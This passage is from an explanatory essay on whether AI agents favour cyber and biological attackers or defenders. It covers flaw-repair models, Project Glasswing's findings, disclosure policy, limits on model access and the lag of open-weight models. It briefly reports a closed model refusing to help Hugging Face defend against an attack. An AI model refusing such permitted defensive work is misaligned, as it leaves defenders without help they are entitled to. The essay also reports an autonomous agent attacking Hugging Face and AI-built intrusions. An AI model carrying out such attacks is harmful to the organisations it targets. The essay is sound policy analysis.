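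A higher ceiling would mean harm that no comparable attacker could have caused before. None of the recorded intrusions or AI-assisted plots has come close to this. Kempkey and colleagues give drone swarms as one possible route. By 2025, Ukrainian units had software that let one person choose a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike, and armed groups might eventually obtain similar software. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Natural defences might be unable to break these organisms down. In 2024, scientists warning about mirror bacteria estimated that they could be one to a few decades away, and Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might shorten that time.

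Both examples require work that would be very hard for an individual to do at home, even with an excellent agent. Advances in AI would probably first increase the maximum harm that armies, well-equipped laboratories and organised groups could cause. The maximum for a lone non-expert would rise only later, once the necessary equipment had also become cheap and easy to use.

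## Whether defence and limits on access cancel the effect

An agent that can help a stranger break into the clinics' booking service can also help the service's maker find and fix the flaw first. More capable attackers need not cause more harm if defenders gain at least as much from agents, or if companies can keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. In computer security, defenders gained a great deal in 2026, but they became much faster at finding flaws than at fixing them.

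### One flaw against all of them

A defender has to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. But a defender's work also reaches further, because when the maker of a program repairs a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it from attacks that use that flaw.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled attacks that use flaws the defender hasn't discovered. They found that when both sides invest little, further investment by both favours the attacker, and when both invest a lot, it favours the defender. As a simplified example, suppose each side independently finds any given flaw in a program with probability *x*, and the defender instantly repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). As both sides invest more and *x*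 increases, this probability rises until *x* reaches 1/2, then falls.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

The bottom rows show the hopeful case, in which agents get so good at finding flaws that almost none are left for attackers. That is hard to achieve. In the fourth row, a defender who has repaired 90% of the flaws is still very likely to have left one that the attacker knows.

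Instant repair is the least realistic assumption. If the defender finds flaws but repairs only a share *r* of them before an attacker can use them, the probability becomes *x*(1 − *rx*). When *r* is below a half, this keeps rising until *x* = 1, so better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. If each side finds 99% of flaws but the defender repairs only a third of those it finds in time, the attacker has about 13 usable flaws, compared with 0.2 under instant repair. Whether agents help defenders more than attackers may therefore depend more on how quickly people repair flaws than on how well agents search for them.

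Defenders also have to make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that leading technology companies can be expected to do so, but that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result gives little reassurance to an organisation that spends almost nothing on security. The five clinics, with their old computers, are closer to that kind of organisation.

Spending more on defence may not be enough, even for organisations that can afford it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much insecurity an extra unit of the attacker's AI adds with how much an extra unit of the defender's AI removes. The defender can start with the advantage, but the attacker's AI also makes the defender's AI less effective, and this loss grows as the defender adds more AI. The defender's lead can therefore shrink as its own spending grows, which is nearly the opposite of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result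 at high levels of investment. The models differ because they make different assumptions about what defensive spending buys. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is a better fit for spending that permanently removes flaws, and the 2026 model for spending on systems that try to recognise intruders.

Defenders can also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can spend on finding weaknesses in advance or on responding faster after a break-in. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best in the model by spending all the extra money on response, which becomes 2.4 times as fast. The chance that a break-in lasts more than twice the usual repair time then falls from about 14% to under 1%. Attackers still gain from attacking, but they have less time to do harm. Since agents make attacks cheaper, this is probably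 the most useful of the three models for a hospital or a water company.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest test of defensive AI so far. Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through the programme in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

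Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard shows how far those findings had got by November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
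| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the reports had skipped the outside review, so the rows are not a strict sequence. The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only the 217 repairs marked in Anthropic's list of individual findings and compares them with all 37,966 candidates. That comparison is unfair, since maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of it is justified. The public count also leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products without announcing them.

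VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic now offers a service that sends them findings no person has reviewed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of these reports. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. In May, several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

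VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could equally be low because defenders found and repaired the flaws before attackers could use them.

Flaws are fixed much faster when the people who find them own the code. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The *r* in the example above seems to be high for a well-staffed company and low for a volunteer project, even though the company's products may depend on the volunteers' code. A fix also protects only those who install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many have.

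People who find a software flaw usually give the maintainer 90 days before they publish it. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it would allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because different models increasingly find the same flaws. If outsiders have a 5% chance of rediscovering a flaw in any month, the chance that they find it within three months is 14%. If the monthly chance is 30%, the three-month chance is 66%. A longer delay then protects users less, although publishing an unrepaired flaw also informs attackers who would have missed it. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as the programs that run critical infrastructure.

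### An attack stopped and a queue of victims

Defenders sometimes act before criminals can carry out an attack. On May 11, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a criminal group that was planning a mass attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google had high confidence that the group had used an AI model to find the flaw and build the attack, the first such case Google had identified. Google also found the flaw, told the maker and disrupted the operation. It says it "may have prevented" the attack, because nobody can be sure what the criminals would have achieved.

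By autumn, the firms that help hacking victims were short of staff. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most had seen far more breaches in October, often 30% to 100% more than in October 2025 or the rest of 2026. On October 29, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had between January and June. In mid-November, Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported the same strain at those three firms.

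The number of victims turned away exaggerates the rise in attacks. A firm that can take 100 cases a month and usually gets 90 turns nobody away. If cases rise by half, to 135, it turns away 35. Sygnia's own count of attacks had tripled, far less than the rise in refusals. Not every firm saw a surge. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as a year earlier. Rapid7 had 41% more incidents but no increase in severe ones, and one of its vice presidents is wary of the idea that attackers with AI are overwhelming defenders.

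Both accounts can be right because they measure different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "the balance" to mean how tempting attacks are, how much damage they do or how difficult they are. In October, attacks seem to have become more frequent without becoming more severe on average, at least for Rapid7's customers. But a shortage of responders can make an ordinary break-in worse, because the intruder stays longer.

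Finding software flaws can cause disruption even when defenders do it. On October 21, several European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. The public lost services while engineers worked on repairs.

### Keeping the best models back

Unlike defence, limits on access reduce the number of people who can use an ability. AI companies have three main ways to do this. They can release a model only to chosen users, train it or add filters so that it refuses harmful requests, and close the accounts of people who misuse it.

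Anthropic chose the first option for Mythos Preview because, it wrote in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In October it merged Glasswing with a programme for verified security professionals, creating three levels of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. This gives more defenders the strongest tools, but it also creates more accounts that a criminal could steal or an insider could misuse.

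Refusals and account closures affect far more people. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists filters, protections inside the model and disabled accounts among the company's measures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that over eight months it had disrupted a range of operations that tried to misuse Claude. These measures raise an attacker's costs, but Google also describes an organised trade in anonymous access to AI models, so losing an account is often only an inconvenience. It may hinder a beginner more than a professional, unless the beginner is already using somebody else's account, as the novice who broke into 14 companies was.

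Limits can also block defenders, as OALABS found when it studied the intruder's logs. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company asked a closed model for help, but it refused. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), to help fight off the attack.

### Whom the limits are meant to stop

Companies decide how strictly to guard a model partly based on whom it could help and how much. They define these criteria differently in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for handling dangerous abilities, and legal definitions differ too. The company definitions below date from 2025, and companies revise them often.

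| Document | Person or group of concern | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" level | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
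| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough help with such weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Malicious actors" in general | Significantly lower barriers to such weapons or to large cyberattacks, or significantly greater impact |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Nobody in particular | A risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion, through expert-level help with such weapons, an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or certain other routes |

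Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of a "novice" assume more skill than a complete beginner has. They cover a chemistry graduate, who already has some of the necessary skills, but not the clinic manager, who has no scientific training. A model could therefore cross these thresholds without being useful to most of the public, and a trial on complete beginners could find no benefit even if a graduate would gain a lot. The participants in the Cambridge laboratory trial, mostly undergraduates, were between complete beginners and graduates in skill.

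How much help a model appears to add depends as much on the baseline as on the person using it. The Cambridge trial compared AI with the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021. If a free open-weight model already gives a novice most of the help that a new closed model would, the new model adds little to what is available today, but a lot to what was available in 2021. Using the older baseline stops companies from gradually weakening their safeguards by each pointing to what the others have already released, but it is less useful for estimating how much harm one more release would cause.

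OpenAI's "High" level for computer attacks covers models that remove the bottlenecks that keep such operations from growing, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. The definition does not mention novices, which fits the record of intrusions, where agents have helped professionals at least as clearly as beginners.

California's law also sets its threshold by the size of the harm, mostly regardless of the attacker's skill. It requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks, but it doesn't stop them from releasing a model. The harm it describes is smaller than the mass catastrophes in most expert surveys. On October 29, for example, thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, six times the law's financial threshold. The theft would count under the law only if a frontier model had carried out the attack without meaningful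 human oversight, or had escaped control, and it isn't clear how much AI contributed.

The law's main duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why a fixed threshold like this becomes less useful. As training methods improve, more developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, and so stay below the threshold.

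### How much time restriction buys

Most of these limits don't work on open-weight models, and a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a restricted one, anyone with the hardware to run the open model can use those capabilities despite the restriction.

An open-weight model took about five months to reach abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in attacking software. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. On September 29, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. In tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as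 dangerous, but a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

A five-month lag is within the range of earlier estimates for AI in general. Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at roughly a year in 2024 and at about three months in October 2025. These averages come from general benchmarks, so the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or longer.

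By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. They could in the attack on 1,200 websites, where the hacker had combined models from DeepSeek, which releases its weights, with Claude Code, which Anthropic can monitor. Restricting only open models, or only closed ones, might not have stopped that attack.

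If restricting access only delays the spread of an ability, the value of the restriction depends on what people do in the meantime. The policy researcher Helen Toner called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, and argued that governments should use it to prepare instead of trying to keep AI abilities scarce permanently. Glasswing is an attempt to use the interval this way. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day, the software's maker takes two weeks to repair it (Anthropic's average for serious flaws) and a hospital takes four months to install the update. With a five-month head start, the hospital is protected against that flaw two weeks before attackers get a similar model, but with a three-month head start it is exposed for six weeks.

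The clinics' old computers, which only a licensed technician may work on, could miss either deadline, and so could much open-source software. If the 629 repairs took seven months, clearing the other 4,458 reported flaws at the same rate would take more than four years. The pace should improve, since many reports are recent and agents can both find flaws and write repairs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to getting repairs made and installed. But the interval has been far shorter than the time needed to clear the backlog, and the next model will create another backlog.

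### When there is no update to install

A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, and once clinics have installed it, that particular attack no longer works on them, whatever model the attacker has. Delaying attackers' access to a model by a few months can therefore do lasting good, because it gives clinics time to install repairs. Engineers have no equivalent flaw to remove when a virus infects people.

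A remedy can take months to reach people even when it is designed quickly. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but US regulators authorised it only in December, after trials and manufacturing. AI could shorten the design stage much more easily than the later stages, but design was already the shortest. During such delays, an outbreak that doubles every week would grow from one case to about a thousand in ten weeks and a million in twenty.

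A better model doesn't necessarily provide a better defence, either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours attack over defence and that AI may increase that advantage. This is a single study, and it addresses the general balance between attack and defence rather than what novices have managed in practice.

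Digital attacks can also cause physical harm. If attackers damage equipment at a power station, engineers have to obtain and fit new parts to restore electricity, even after removing the attackers from the computers. Operators are often slow to update infrastructure software because they can't easily shut down a water plant to install a patch.

Limits on access, however, may work better for physical supplies than for models. A downloaded model can be copied without limit, but a laboratory needs new supplies for each attempt, and companies can check who is ordering them. These checks still work after open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. For biology, the months gained by restricting models are therefore best used to build defences that work whatever the attacker knows, such as tighter control of materials, earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks.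 Most of these take years to put in place, so a five-month delay helps only if the work has already begun.
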